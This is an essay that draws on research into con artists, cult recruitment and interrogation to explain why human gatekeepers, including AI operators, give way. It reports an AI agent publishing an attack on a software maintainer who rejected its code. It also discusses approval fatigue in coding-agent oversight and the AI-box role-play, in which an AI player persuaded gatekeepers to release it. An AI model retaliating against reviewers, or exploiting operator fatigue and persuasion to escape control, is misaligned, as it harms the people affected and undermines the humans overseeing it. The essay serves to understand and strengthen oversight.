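# What Con Artists, Cult Recruiters and Interrogators Reveal About Gatekeeper Vulnerability

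## What is a gatekeeper, and why study people who deceive and pressure?

A gatekeeper is a person who must say yes before money moves, a door opens, a record changes or a program runs. A bank teller is a gatekeeper because a customer who asks for thirty thousand pounds in cash gets it only if the teller agrees. A nurse guards drugs and patients' records, a prison officer guards a door, and a software maintainer (someone who looks after a shared piece of code) decides which changes from outsiders to accept. Anyone who wants what a gatekeeper guards, here called the influencer, can try to bypass the gatekeeper or to influence the gatekeeper's decision. Security specialists call the second approach social engineering, which means getting past a security measure by deceiving or pressuring the people who run it.

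Banks, hospitals and prisons train their gatekeepers and warn them about the tactics they are likely to face, but some gatekeepers still give in. Researchers on fraud, police interrogation and closed religious groups have asked why for decades. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because companies rely on people to supervise AI systems that can act on their own. These people, called operators, approve a system's actions, review its work or decide whether it continues. The word "gatekeeper" entered AI discussion in 2002 through a role-play devised by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which one person plays a confined AI and another, the gatekeeper, can release it.

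"Operator" also has a looser use. In 2026 an AI agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library matplotlib, after he rejected its code. He describes the attack in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), which the AI Incident Database reprints. The Shamblog's follow-up of the same title uses "operator" for the anonymous person who started the agent and, by their own account, barely supervised it. Shambaugh was the gatekeeper, and nobody was doing an operator's job in the stricter sense.

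### What operators do

Some operators approve an AI agent's actions one at a time. An agent is an AI system that can use tools to act, for instance by running commands or editing files. For a long time, Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked its user before doing either. Users clicked "approve" so often that they stopped paying close attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Gomes and McPeak describe the same problem at Cursor, a rival coding tool, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*.

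Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most commands are harmless, so that figure alone is not alarming. A test with 1,053 paid professionals is more worrying. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a plainly dangerous command, and only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Routine was enough to produce these approvals, since nobody was pressing the testers or telling them a story. Since August 2026, an automated check has handled most approvals by default on several of Anthropic's plans. Claude Code returns to asking the user after the check has blocked three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, so the user now tends to get involved when something is already in dispute.

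Experience also changes the gatekeeper's job. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run with no approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions behind them do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is probably right, but users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Much of that is steering, which is a different skill from noticing something dangerous.

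Other operators review finished or proposed work, such as a report, a plan or a block of code. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests. A reviewer has one large thing to judge and usually more time, but may know little about the work beyond what the system has written. Under *Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, a reviewer overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output and set that output aside. The reviewer must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, though awareness does not guarantee resisting it. These duties start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*.

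Other gatekeepers are operators who work with a system through one long conversation, setting it tasks, answering its questions and hearing what it proposes next. When Claude Code stopped on its own, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Users often want that choice, but it means that the supervised system writes the options its supervisor picks from. An AI system's ability to persuade, which researchers have begun to measure, would matter most in this role.

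### Complying, agreeing and believing

In an invented example, Ruth approves payments at a building firm. A man phones, says he works for the finance director, and wants a new supplier paid by four o'clock.

Suppose Ruth thinks the invoice looks wrong but pays it to avoid a row. This is compliance, doing what someone asks whether or not one believes it is right. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004), in *Social Influence*, define it as acquiescence to a request. Suppose instead the caller explains that the usual supplier has gone bankrupt, and Ruth finds this reasonable and pays. This is persuasion, because she changed her mind before she paid. Finally, suppose she pays under protest, and the caller gets her to note in the file that she checked the supplier. A month later she believes that the payment was sound and that checks on new suppliers waste everyone's time. This is internalization, coming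 to believe what one was pressed to say or do.

The psychologist Herbert Kelman worked on these distinctions for fifty years. In *Interests, Relationships, Identities* (2006), he reserves "compliance" for giving in to gain a reward or approval, or to avoid punishment or disapproval. In his account, compliant behaviour shows only while the influencer can observe it, whereas people express an internalized belief whenever the subject comes up. Identification, which he places between the two, means going along to keep a relationship that is part of how one sees oneself. Ruth, for example, might pay because she likes being the person the director's office can count on.

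In an experiment published in 1958, Kelman tested the scheme on Black college freshmen, who heard a recorded interview about the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling on school segregation. In different versions, the speaker came across as having power over rewards, as attractive, as credible, or as none of these. Each student then filled in one questionnaire that the speaker would see, one that only brought the speaker to mind, and one that did neither. Students who had heard the powerful speaker showed a change of attitude only on the questionnaire that the speaker would see, while those who had heard the credible speaker showed it on all three.

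An earlier experiment of his shows the difference between compliance and belief more clearly. Seventh-grade pupils heard a talk about comic books that went against their own views, then wrote essays. Strong instructions and an assured reward produced the most essays in line with the talk, but pupils under lighter pressure changed their opinions more. A classroom is very different from a payments office, but the result gives some reason to doubt that heavy pressure is a good way to change people's minds.

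The firm loses the money in every version of Ruth's story, but what could have saved it differs. A colleague who rings ten minutes later and asks "are you sure?" has a fair chance of saving it if Ruth complied against her own judgement, but a much smaller one if she has come to believe the payment was right.

Forewarning means telling people in advance that someone will try to influence them, or how they will try. Ruth's firm might send her on a yearly course about fraud. It might also send her a note at nine on the morning of the call, saying that callers who claim to work for the finance director are asking for payments to new suppliers. Most people would call both of these warnings, but the course is general training, and months later Ruth must recognise for herself that this call is an example of what the trainer described. The note describes the call specifically enough that she doesn't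 have to make that connection herself.

Most laboratory research on forewarning concerns something closer to the note. Wood and Quinn's *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (2003) pooled experiments in which people heard of a coming appeal no more than 15 minutes beforehand. It distinguished warnings that somebody intends to persuade from warnings that name the topic and the position, and it excluded studies that gave people counter-arguments to practise on. Findings about "forewarned" people therefore usually describe people who were warned recently about one particular message, which is a different position from that of an operator who took a course on deceptive AI last spring.

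### Four fields to learn from

Experiments can only partly explain why people give way even after being warned, because no ethics board would let a psychologist take a stranger's savings. Cialdini and Goldstein note that few studies of obedience are true experiments that measure what people do, probably for ethical reasons, and that some researchers ask volunteers to role-play instead. Con artists, recruiters and interrogators work under much looser limits, or none.

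Another reason to study people who gain compliance for a living, according to Rhoads and Cialdini in *The Business of Influence*, is that they keep the methods that work, teach them to trainees and drop the ones that fail. The habits of salespeople and fundraisers should therefore show what moves people most. Cialdini joined in such work as an observer and identified six principles: reciprocity, consistency, social validation, liking, authority and scarcity. The argument is good for finding candidate methods but weaker for judging how strong they are, because a method survives if it is profitable, and a swindler who sends a million messages can profit even if nearly all of them fail.

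Of the four fields, fraud is closest to supervision in that the target has something to guard, has often been warned, and relies on the influencer for much of what they know about the situation. But most fraud victims are guarding their own money against a stranger who then disappears, whereas an operator guards something for an employer and deals with the same system every working day.

High-control groups (commonly called "cults", though the term is disputed) regulate their members' contacts, information, time and beliefs to an unusual degree. In these groups, influence builds up over months, as it might between an operator and a system in daily use. The operator, however, goes home in the evening to people who have no stake in the system. Kelman observed that beliefs produced by "thought reform" go deeper than outward conformity but still depend heavily on outside support, which suggests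 that going home makes a large difference.

Police interrogation sometimes leads innocent people to confess, against one of the strongest interests a person can have. A suspect can come to rely on the interrogator's account of the evidence, as an operator can on the system's. But the interrogator has power over the suspect, who often cannot leave the room, whereas the operator has power over the system and can, at least in principle, switch it off.

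Magicians and stage hypnotists shape choices that their volunteers feel they made freely, and a system that gives an operator a list of options could shape the operator's choice in a similar way. The volunteers, however, have agreed to take part, want the trick to work and lose nothing when it does.

No single field matches the operator's position, but conditions that recur across several fields might also apply to it. The nine candidates include isolation from outside advice, time pressure or fatigue, and belief in one's own immunity.

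### Reading the evidence

Cases of deception and pressure become famous because the influence worked, while failed attempts get little attention. A collection of famous cases can show that such influence is possible, and sometimes how it came about, but not how often it happens. Surveys also reach people who resisted, but they rely on memory. Respondents forget, some are ashamed, and those who were completely fooled may still not know it.

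Experiments include everyone's results, even those of people who refused, but the stakes are low. Anthropic's testers knew they were being evaluated, and they worked in a test environment on code that was not theirs. An engineer who could lose a live database might well read more carefully. However, Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences in the users and their tasks. Anthropic was also arguing for the switch to the automated check. Still, the two results together are better evidence than either alone.

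A base rate is how often an outcome occurs among everyone exposed to an influence attempt, including those who resisted. Suppose six clerks, including Ruth, paid the man on the phone. If he rang ten clerks, he succeeded 60% of the time and is formidable. If he rang 3,000, he succeeded 0.2% of the time. Now suppose a second swindler posts the same invoice to another 3,000 clerks without ringing them, and six of them also pay. Then the first man's calls added nothing, and his success reflects how often busy offices pay invoices rather than any skill at manipulation.

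Rhoads and Cialdini describe a real comparison of this kind. Researchers stopped people on a pavement in Arizona and asked them to chaperone a group of juvenile delinquents on a day trip to the zoo. Of those who heard only this request, 17% agreed, compared with 50% of those who had just turned down a much larger one. The technique therefore accounts for about 33 percentage points, though without the first group a reader might credit it with the whole 50%.

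A low failure rate is much less reassuring for a job that involves handling many requests than for a single request. At a rate of 0.2%, an operator who faces 500 bad requests will let one through on average.

Yudkowsky's own page on his role-play records two runs, and the person playing the AI got out in both. A wiki entry, *AI-box experiment*, counts five runs, with two losses among the later three, so the AI player won three out of five. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He took on only people who said they could not imagine being persuaded, and the players keep their conversations secret, so nobody else can check them. The stakes were also small at first, with the gatekeepers in the first two games giving up ten and twenty dollars by opening the box. A sceptical essay, *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, counters that prison guards rarely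 let prisoners go, even prisoners cleverer than they are. The comparison is reasonable in that a guard who did so would risk a job and perhaps a prison sentence, but it leaves out how many prisoners try to talk their way out, and presumably most never do.

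## Why do informed and confident people fall for fraud?

*The Scammers' Psychological Warfare* (Hanoch, Wood and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on fraud, describes a senior manager at an investment firm who lost £300,000 to cryptocurrency swindlers. He knew more about investing than most people, and he tested the scheme with a small sum before trusting it. The review's other cases include a dentist, a neurologist and a journalist who sometimes writes about money. Ignorance doesn't explain much in these cases, which makes them more relevant to trained gatekeepers than the stereotype of a confused pensioner.

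### Inside a long fraud

The manager's case resembles what criminals call "pig butchering", a fraud that combines friendship or romance with a fake investment and can run for months.

First contact usually looks ordinary. Huang, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 71 people in Chongqing, China, whose cases the police had on record, for *Psychological Processes of Telecommunications Fraud*. Some had received a message from what looked like a classmate's account, others a call from a supposed shop assistant or police officer. At this stage the target knows only that someone plausible has got in touch, and replying seems harmless. In one study of prize-draw letters that Hanoch and colleagues discuss, a participant reasoned that ringing a fake sender would be "just a waste of time". People who think this way expect to notice a trick before they lose anything.

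Then the scammer builds trust. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a language model to play invented victims. It held conversations with 568 scammers, which lasted 7.8 days on average and up to 46 days, according to Help Net Security's *The long conversations that reveal how scammers work*. Most scammers tried to move to another messaging service, usually within about 24 messages, but payment methods and financial apps came up only after a median of 75. By then, a real target would have exchanged dozens of messages about meals, walks and family with somebody who had asked for no money. Most of us judge strangers partly by whether they want something from us, so a patient scammer seems more trustworthy. These conversations show what scammers do, but not how victims reason, because the invented people had no savings to lose.

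The fraudster then lets the victim complete a small transaction. The investment manager put in a little money, made a profit and withdrew it to his bank account. One of Huang and colleagues' interviewees received three payments of ¥60.5, ¥390 and ¥365.47, about $120 altogether. A careful person would run this kind of test, but the result barely helps to tell an honest platform from a fraudulent one. Evidence should change a belief only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than under another, and a swindler who hopes for a large deposit next month pays out small withdrawals just as an honest platform does.

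After a month, the manager learned that he had to raise his stake to £10,000 to continue trading. He did, and the profits kept rising. Soon he was invited to a special event with a minimum investment of £100,000. He would surely have dismissed that figure on the first day, but by now the platform had, as far as he could see, kept every promise. Psychologists call this graded commitment, where each small agreement makes the next, larger one easier. Before sending the money, he checked with a customer service representative. In frauds of this type, the swindlers control the app, the gains it displays and the support desk, so a check like his leads back to them.

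Long frauds rely more on familiarity and patience than on urgency, which often comes late. In Huang and colleagues' interviews, pressure often followed a sudden setback, such as a "frozen" loan or a "failed" task that left the victim owing ¥7,300. The victim, who had been hoping for a gain, was now trying to prevent a loss, and acting quickly would have been sensible if the account were real.

Scammers also give their targets a reason for secrecy. The journalist Charlotte Cowles believed that a CIA officer was protecting her savings while he cleared her of serious crimes. The supposed officer told her to speak to no one, which would have been sensible if his story had been true. She handed over $50,000 in cash. This fraud was quick, but in longer ones, moving the conversation to a private channel has some of the same effect.

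What an outsider can do depends partly on what the victim has come to believe. Daniel, the dentist, was queuing to buy another $400 of gift cards for an invented court fine when a shop assistant took him aside and told him to hang up. Mr Lee, a retired engineer of 82, had sent more than $900,000 to an online fiancée. His bank's president and an FBI agent both told him it was a scam, and he believed neither. Daniel was complying out of fear, whereas Mr Lee was sure that the woman existed and set off by car to meet her. (An evaluation also found signs of early cognitive decline.)

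Payment warnings can fail for a similar reason. Wen, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Mental States*, interviewed 17 young victims in China. About half had seen a warning from the payment platform as they paid. Those who ignored it said they thought it was a general notice meant for other people, or a bug. Two of the 17 asked the scammer about the warning.

Finally, the victim tries to withdraw the money and learns that they must first pay a tax or fee. Discover Magazine's *Scammers use modern tech and psychology to manipulate their victims* gives the example of a $3,000 customs tax, demanded with an official-looking letter, on gold bars that the scammer had promised to share. Suppose an account shows $100,000 and the fee is $3,000. A simple expected-value calculation favors paying if the chance that the money exists is above 3%, so a victim could be 90% sure of being cheated and still pay.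 But the calculation assumes this is the last fee, and another usually follows.

Wen and colleagues attribute one interviewee's decision to continue, even though "I truly sometimes suspected he was a liar", to confirmation bias and a lack of critical thinking. They also describe victims who have already lost some of their money as anxious and concerned about what they have spent so far (sunk costs). These explanations are plausible, but given the sums involved, someone thinking calmly might pay too. Some victims later hear from someone posing as a police officer, who offers to recover their money and asks for their account details to do it.

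All of these interviewees described a fraud that had worked, so neither set of interviews can show how many people stop replying after the third message.

### Recorded pitches and known victims

Undercover recordings show what fraudsters say without relying on anyone's memory. *The Psychology of Consumer Fraud* (Shadel and Pak, 2007) analysed 128 tapes that 12 law-enforcement agencies made between 1995 and 2003. Investigators had diverted the phone lines of known elderly fraud victims to an office, where an investigator posed as the victim and taped whoever called. Shadel and Pak, who worked for the American older people's organisation AARP, looked for 12 influence tactics and found that callers combined several in a single pitch and fitted the pitch to the person.

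Worksheets that police seized from fraudulent call centres show how callers tailored their pitches to each victim. One caller, the "opener", asked about age, marriage, income and past winnings, and a second, the "closer", used the answers. A note on one sheet reads "Husband died of cancer- ask to donate to cancer society." Fraudsters can thus choose a story based on what a person has revealed in small talk.

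The tapes cannot show which tactics succeed, because the listener was an investigator who was never going to fall for the pitch. The callers were also ringing people who had already lost money to fraud, so their pitches may not be typical of those other people hear.

Shadel and Pak also surveyed 80 victims of investment fraud, 80 victims of lottery fraud and 160 non-victims from the general population. The investment victims did better on basic financial literacy than the non-victims. Both groups of victims were more likely than non-victims to have been through some unrelated misfortune, and more willing to listen to sales pitches from strangers. In a second survey, of 125 investment victims and 258 non-victims, the victims again did better on financial literacy but did worse on a test of "persuasion literacy", the ability to recognise lines that con artists use.

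This does not show that financial knowledge makes people easier to cheat, because swindlers selling investments look for people with money to invest, who tend to know about investing. Suppose they approach 200 knowledgeable people, of whom 10% pay, and 50 others, of whom 20% pay. Then 20 of the 30 victims are knowledgeable, even though knowledge halved the risk of paying for those approached.

### Does knowing about money protect people?

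One way round this problem is to compare only people whom scammers have approached. *Does One Size Fit All?* (DeLiema, Li and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,375 Americans and Canadians who had reported a scam to the Better Business Bureau, a consumer organisation. About 650 had ignored the approach, 719 had responded, and 307 of those had lost money. When the scam promised a reward, people with higher financial literacy were less likely to lose money, the opposite of what the tape study's victims would suggest. People with higher incomes or some college education were more likely to lose money in these scams, so general education did not have the same effect as knowing about finance. Whether financial literacy also helps against threats, such as a fake tax demand, is unclear, because the paper reports in one place that it does and in another that it doesn't.

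Having heard of the particular scam was the most consistent protection and was associated with up to 86% lower vulnerability. People who chose not to discuss a tempting offer with anyone lost money more often, as did those who had nobody to discuss a threat with. These are only associations, and someone already deep in a fraud may keep quiet because the scammer insisted on it. The respondents were also all people who had recognised the scam at some point and reported it. Experiments that warn or train people provide better evidence of cause and effect.

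In *Financial Fraud among Older Americans*, DeLiema, Deevy and colleagues (2018) questioned a random sample of 1,268 people aged 50 and over through the Health and Retirement Study, a long-running US survey, so that they didn't have to rely on people who come forward. People who scored higher on three financial literacy questions were less likely to have invested after a call or email from a stranger, but more likely to have invested after a seminar with a free meal.

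Both results are fragile. Only about 11 people had invested through a stranger and about 33 through a seminar. The study also counted any investment from a free-meal seminar as fraud, although some may have been sound. Financially literate people may also attend more of these seminars. The data on health, wealth and education came from 2010, before the frauds. But the financial literacy questions were in the same 2016 interview as the fraud questions, so some victims may have learned about finance because of their losses.

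Researchers also mean different things by susceptibility. Hanoch and colleagues describe two analyses of the same Chinese household survey. One found that people with higher financial literacy were better at detecting fraud. The other looked at who had become a victim and found more victims at the low and high ends of the literacy scale than in the middle. These results can both be right if knowledgeable people are better at spotting fraud but also encounter more of it.

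Financial literacy probably helps people recognize an offer of impossible returns, but does much less to protect them from scams that exploit fear or affection. The evidence that knowing the particular trick protects people is more consistent than the evidence for general financial knowledge. In the payments office described earlier, the morning note about that day's callers probably protects staff more than a good grasp of accounting does.

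### Confidence

Fontes, Valdes and colleagues (2026), in *Confident you can detect financial fraud?*, surveyed 1,004 American adults for the FINRA Foundation, the educational arm of the body that oversees US brokers. Before mentioning fraud, they first asked whether respondents would invest in something that promised a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25% a year for five years. No honest investment can promise that, yet 63% said they would, 21% "definitely" and 42% "probably". Later in the survey, 71% were confident that they could identify a fraud before they lost any money. Investors were more likely than non-investors to take the offer (72% compared with 52%), and 75% of investors were confident that they could identify a fraud in time.

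This is weaker evidence of overconfidence than it looks, because the offer was hypothetical. Respondents couldn't look the company up, and some may have accepted the guarantee as part of the question, which would make yes the right answer. The answers also don't track actual losses very well. In the same survey, people earning over $100,000 were more likely to take the offer than those earning under $50,000 (74% and 58%), but about half as likely to have lost money to fraud in the past year (10% and 19%).

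Among people who had lost money in the past year, only 42% were confident, compared with 76% of the rest. It is more likely that losing money had lowered their confidence than that confidence had protected the others. People who kept up with news about fraud were also more likely to have lost money (15%, compared with 12% of those who did not). Fontes and colleagues suggest that many people start reading about fraud only after it happens to them, which could hide any benefit of being informed.

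Two other findings support the idea that confidence is a risk. In DeLiema and colleagues' survey of people who had reported scams, those who rated themselves good at everyday financial matters were more likely to lose money to threats. In the Rush Memory and Aging Project, a study of older people in the Chicago area, those who overestimated their financial knowledge were more susceptible to scams. Believing oneself immune plausibly makes people drop their guard, but the evidence is weaker than the headline figures from the FINRA survey make it seem.

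### Hurry, stress and what remains unknown

Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025) tested the effect of time pressure in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*. They showed 16 short scenarios, half fraudulent and half legitimate, to 170 people in China. Some scenarios concerned a gain, such as a prize, and others a loss to avoid, such as a problem with an account. Half of the participants had a time limit for each scenario, set slightly above the average time the other half had taken.

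The researchers scored each person with a measure called d′ (d-prime), where z converts a rate into standard units:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

A hit is calling a fraudulent message fraudulent, and a false alarm is calling a legitimate one fraudulent. Suspicion alone does not raise d′, which measures how well someone tells the two kinds of message apart. Someone who distrusts everything has equally high rates of hits and false alarms, so their d′ is zero.

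Participants' combined scores for gains and losses averaged 1.70 with a time limit and 2.49 without one. The difference came from the loss scenarios, as the limit had no significant effect on the gain scenarios. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people notice the obvious clue in an offer of easy money even when hurried, whereas a message about a blocked account looks routine and takes longer to examine. If they are right, haste makes people most vulnerable to requests that look normal.

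The effect was modest, and the experiment differed greatly from real fraud. Participants, most of them undergraduates, read messages from no particular sender and had none of their own money at stake. This is closer to receiving a single phishing message than to being deceived by someone who has become a friend over dozens of messages. The experiment also used only four fraudulent scenarios of each type.

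Stress unrelated to the fraud may also make people more vulnerable. *A Moment's Notice* (Williams, Choi-Allum and colleagues, 2022) reports on an AARP survey that questioned 3,280 Americans in detail, including 1,085 who had lost money to a scam. Victims recalled an average of 4.0 stressful life events, compared with 1.9 for the others, which is consistent with the earlier finding about unrelated misfortunes. Victims had also encountered 58% more frauds, so greater exposure may partly explain why they lost money.

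In their review, Hanoch and colleagues describe research on susceptibility as "just emerging" and find no dependable victim profile. Older people generally report fewer frauds than younger people in surveys, but records seized from fraudsters or held by police show more victimisation with age. Results on education and income also conflict. In studies of prize-draw letters, the best predictor of willingness to respond was how people weighed the risks and benefits at that moment. Few experiments have varied stress or strong emotion directly, and little is known about the effects of mental illness.

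In a commentary on the review, Jacob Stanley and David Smith argue that researchers should study frauds as they unfold instead of looking for fixed types of victim. *To Fight Fraud, Psychological Scientists Issue a Call to Arms*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports their view that vulnerability develops over time and depends on circumstances. The long frauds described above support this view, since the investment manager was in a very different position when he withdrew his first small profit than when he later sent his savings.

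The review includes one good base rate. Researchers contacted 644 older Americans about an invented breach of their government accounts and asked for personal information. Of these, 16.4% engaged and gave it, 15% engaged but refused, and the rest did not engage. Roughly half of those who engaged therefore complied. No comparable figure exists for long investment frauds. By some estimates, nearly 90% of fraud victims never report the crime, and nobody counts the approaches that fail.

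## How do high-control groups win commitment, and how often do they fail?

Researchers have counted failed recruitment attempts for at least one high-control group, the Unification Church. Its members regarded its Korean founder, Sun Myung Moon, as the Messiah, and it became notorious in the West in the 1970s. Well-educated young people gave up promising careers to sell flowers for it in the street, and agreed to marry people they had never met. Newspapers explained this as brainwashing and called the converts "Moonies", a name that members now find derogatory, according to the sociologist Eileen Barker. Much of the best evidence on recruitment comes from this one church in the 1970s and early 1980s. Barker argues in *Religious Movements* (1986) that such movements differ more than most people realise, so the evidence may not hold for other groups.

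### From a first invitation to full-time membership

The first invitation may not disclose who is behind it. In the early 1970s, Barker was studying scientists who claimed that science could prove or disprove religious doctrines, and she was flattered to be asked to speak at a London conference with several Nobel laureates. She then discovered that the invitation came from the Unification Church, as she recalls in *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower* (2011). In the San Francisco Bay Area, one of Moon's missionaries set up several community organisations under other names, including the International Re-Education Foundation, according to *Turning Points*, the movement's own history. Someone who accepts such an invitation is agreeing only to spend a few hours at a talk or a dinner.

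The next step was a residential workshop, often a weekend. *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (Galanti, 1984) describes an anthropologist's visit to one in Northern California. She posed as a young woman who had wandered into the church by chance, but she was there to research deprogramming, the practice of holding members against their will until they renounce their group, and she had read a good deal about the church. The local centre had a reputation for hiding its identity from recruits, but by then it had a sign outside and asked her to sign a form stating whose camp it was, and she found this honesty disarming.

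Galanti expected to go short of sleep and protein, but she got up at 8:30 or 9 and ate three meals a day plus snacks. A newspaper reporter who infiltrated another camp arrived at 3 a.m., and the leaders had everyone up for exercises at 6:30, according to *Coping with Triggers* from ICSA, an association that studies cults. Galanti's days were still full, with three long lectures, singing before and after each one, volleyball, group discussions and a talent show. Members also stayed with guests constantly and complimented them. In Liverpool someone told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend", according to a 1984 review of her book in The Spectator.

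Former recruits call this flood of attention "love bombing," and Galanti knew the term. When a member praised her openness one morning, she thought "love bombing" and enjoyed the compliment anyway. On Saturday evening, each person in her group had to name the best part of the day. She had liked the volleyball best, but the others had chosen lectures and films about the church, so she said she had enjoyed meeting nice people, which was also true and made her sound a little more like them.

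By the end of the weekend she still thought the doctrine was ridiculous, but she had become fond of two of the women. She asked the friend who picked her up, a former member, to remind her "what's so bad about the Moonies". She wrote afterwards that she had forgotten the church's abuses of its members, though part of her still remembered them and the knowledge just no longer seemed important.

Knowing about the particular scam was the most consistent protection in the research on fraud, but Galanti's weekend suggests that such knowledge has limits. She had prepared for hunger, exhaustion and glassy-eyed zombies, most of which did not match what she found. When she did recognise a tactic, it still affected her. She went home on Sunday and did not join, so her preparation may have helped her resist recruitment. But she was only one person, and as a researcher with a job to return to, she may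 have been unlikely to join anyway.

After the weekend came a seven-day seminar, and the full sequence lasted 21 days. Guests only had to want a few more days with pleasant people to accept the next stage; they didn't have to believe anything. This is another case of graded commitment, with guests committing time instead of money. When someone wavered, the next step could come quickly. Bill Selig, a former Peace Corps volunteer, had been a member for about two months when he told another member that he might rent an apartment and visit the centre just a few times a week. By seven that evening he was on a train to New York for a 21-day workshop. Selig tells the story with gratitude in *I'll never forget those sisters … they saved me*.

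Full-time members lived together and worked long hours for the movement, which left little time for anyone outside it. Barker notes that some had to part from their parents, spouses and even children. Leaving therefore became harder every year. A man who doubts the doctrine after a month can go back to his old job and flat. After three years he may have no savings and no career to resume, and his wife and all his friends may be members. Even if he thinks Moon is probably not the Messiah, he could still have good reasons to stay.

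### Most people who came did not join

Barker spent years studying the church for *The making of a moonie* (1984). She obtained a list of its British members so she could select interviewees at random, lived in its centres for days or weeks at a time, and used independent funding. She also collected questionnaires from 224 members and 217 people who had been to workshops, according to BRIN, a database of British religious statistics.

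She tracked over 1,000 people who signed up for residential workshops in or near London during 1979. About 90% did not join, and most of those who did had left of their own accord within two years. According to The Spectator's review, 10% joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later.

In *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), the psychiatrist Marc Galanter reports testing people in the United States at several points in the 21-day sequence. Barker notes that his study covered 104 potential converts. After the first two days 71% dropped out, leaving about 30, and 9% of the original group (about nine people) eventually joined. Two researchers in different countries thus found almost the same rate.

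Both rates cover only people who had already agreed to attend a workshop. Members tried to interest many others in the street, so the success rate among everyone they approached must have been much lower. Turnover was also high. Barker estimates that 30,000 or more people may have passed through the church in the West during the 1970s, though it never had more than 10,000 full-time members there at once. When she said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 full-time members, many indignant listeners contacted the station, including the chair of an anti-cult group, who said he knew of hundreds. He may have been right about the number who had ever joined.

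Galanter compared the people who joined the church with those who dropped out late. The two groups accepted the church's beliefs to the same degree and felt equally close to its members, but those who joined had weaker personal ties outside it. If this is right, the late dropouts didn't join because they had somebody to go home to, and their opinion of the doctrine made little difference.

With about nine joiners, that finding could easily be due to chance. The church also cooperated with Galanter's research. Langone points out in *Research on Destructive Cults* that everyone took part in a later study of Galanter's, at a meeting the church had organised, whereas another team that posted 100 questionnaires to members of cultic groups got no replies. Members who answer questions at an official event may give the answers their leaders would like.

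A recruitment method that fails 96% of the time can still do harm. Two years after the workshops, 40 in every 1,000 participants were working full time for the organisers, a rate few weekend courses match. Some of them were no doubt already looking for a religious life. Both researchers compared members with people outside the church, but neither chose at random who went to a workshop, so their figures cannot show how many people the workshops persuaded.

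### Coercion or choice?

Psychiatrists and sociologists have argued for decades about what happens to the minority who stay. The psychiatrist Robert Lifton studied "thought reform" in Communist China and identified eight conditions that produce what he called ideological totalism. These include control over a person's information and contacts, a demand for purity, personal confession, and a special vocabulary that shapes how members think. Others later applied his list to new religions.

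The clinical psychologist Margaret Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe set out a version of this view in *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self*. In their account, a group can turn someone into a "highly deployable agent" by getting them to accept its world view, having other members watch and report on them, and enforcing its rules with psychological, social and material penalties. This describes how a group controls its members more than how it attracts them.

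Sociologists have mostly rejected the idea of brainwashing. John Lofland and Rodney Stark's 1965 essay on becoming a "world-saver" drew on early American followers of Moon. It described converts as people who were already looking for religious answers, made friends with members, and had few strong ties to anyone who would object. Barker argued that a technique cannot be irresistible or irreversible if it fails with nine people out of ten and loses most of the rest within two years. Robbins, in *Constructing Cultist "Mind Control"*, adds that the accusation of mind control hides other conflicts, such as those over the threat these movements pose to established norms and institutions.

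Barker also criticized her own field. Some sociologists gave so many reasons for joining, from idealism to dead-end jobs, that readers might wonder why not every young adult had joined. Few studies used control groups to check whether converts differed from other people.

The two camps were partly looking at different people. Clinicians are more likely to see people who were harmed, as Psychiatric Times observes. According to Barker, supporters of the brainwashing account relied mainly on former members, especially deprogrammed ones, who condemned their old groups far more harshly than those who had left on their own. But sociologists who studied current members needed the movements' permission, and some, including Barker, attended conferences that the Unification Church paid for, which their colleagues criticised at the time.

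The high turnover is strong evidence against the popular picture of helpless victims, but much weaker evidence against Singer and Ofshe, because a group can have great power over the members who remain even if most people never join and many leave. Barker herself mentions researchers who doubted that Lofland and Stark's "social drift" was very different from brainwashing. Both accounts describe a person whose friends increasingly belong to the group, and they disagree mainly over how much the group arranges this and how free the person remains.

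In the 1980s Singer led a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion for the American Psychological Association. In May 1987 one of the association's boards rejected its report, writing that it "lacks the scientific rigor and evenhanded critical approach" that the association required. One outside reviewer, Benjamin Beit-Hallahmi, called brainwashing a sensationalist idea that explained nothing. Another, Jeffrey Fisher, wrote that the task force's field had no good, hard data.

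Opponents of the brainwashing theory later cited this memo as a scientific verdict. *Mind Control in New Religious Movements* quotes a text claiming that the association said such theories "must not be presented as scientific". The board did reject the report, but it also wrote that it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue.

Janja Lalich, a sociologist who once belonged to a radical political group of this kind, takes an intermediate position that she calls "bounded choice". She argues that members still weigh their options and decide, but the group's beliefs and rules have narrowed the options they can take seriously. If a woman believes that leaving would damn her children, for example, her decision to stay is reasonable given that belief, even though no one physically stops her from leaving. The idea fits the high turnover better than brainwashing does, since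 people can come to doubt the belief and leave. But it is harder to test, because almost any decision looks reasonable once an observer grants the beliefs behind it.

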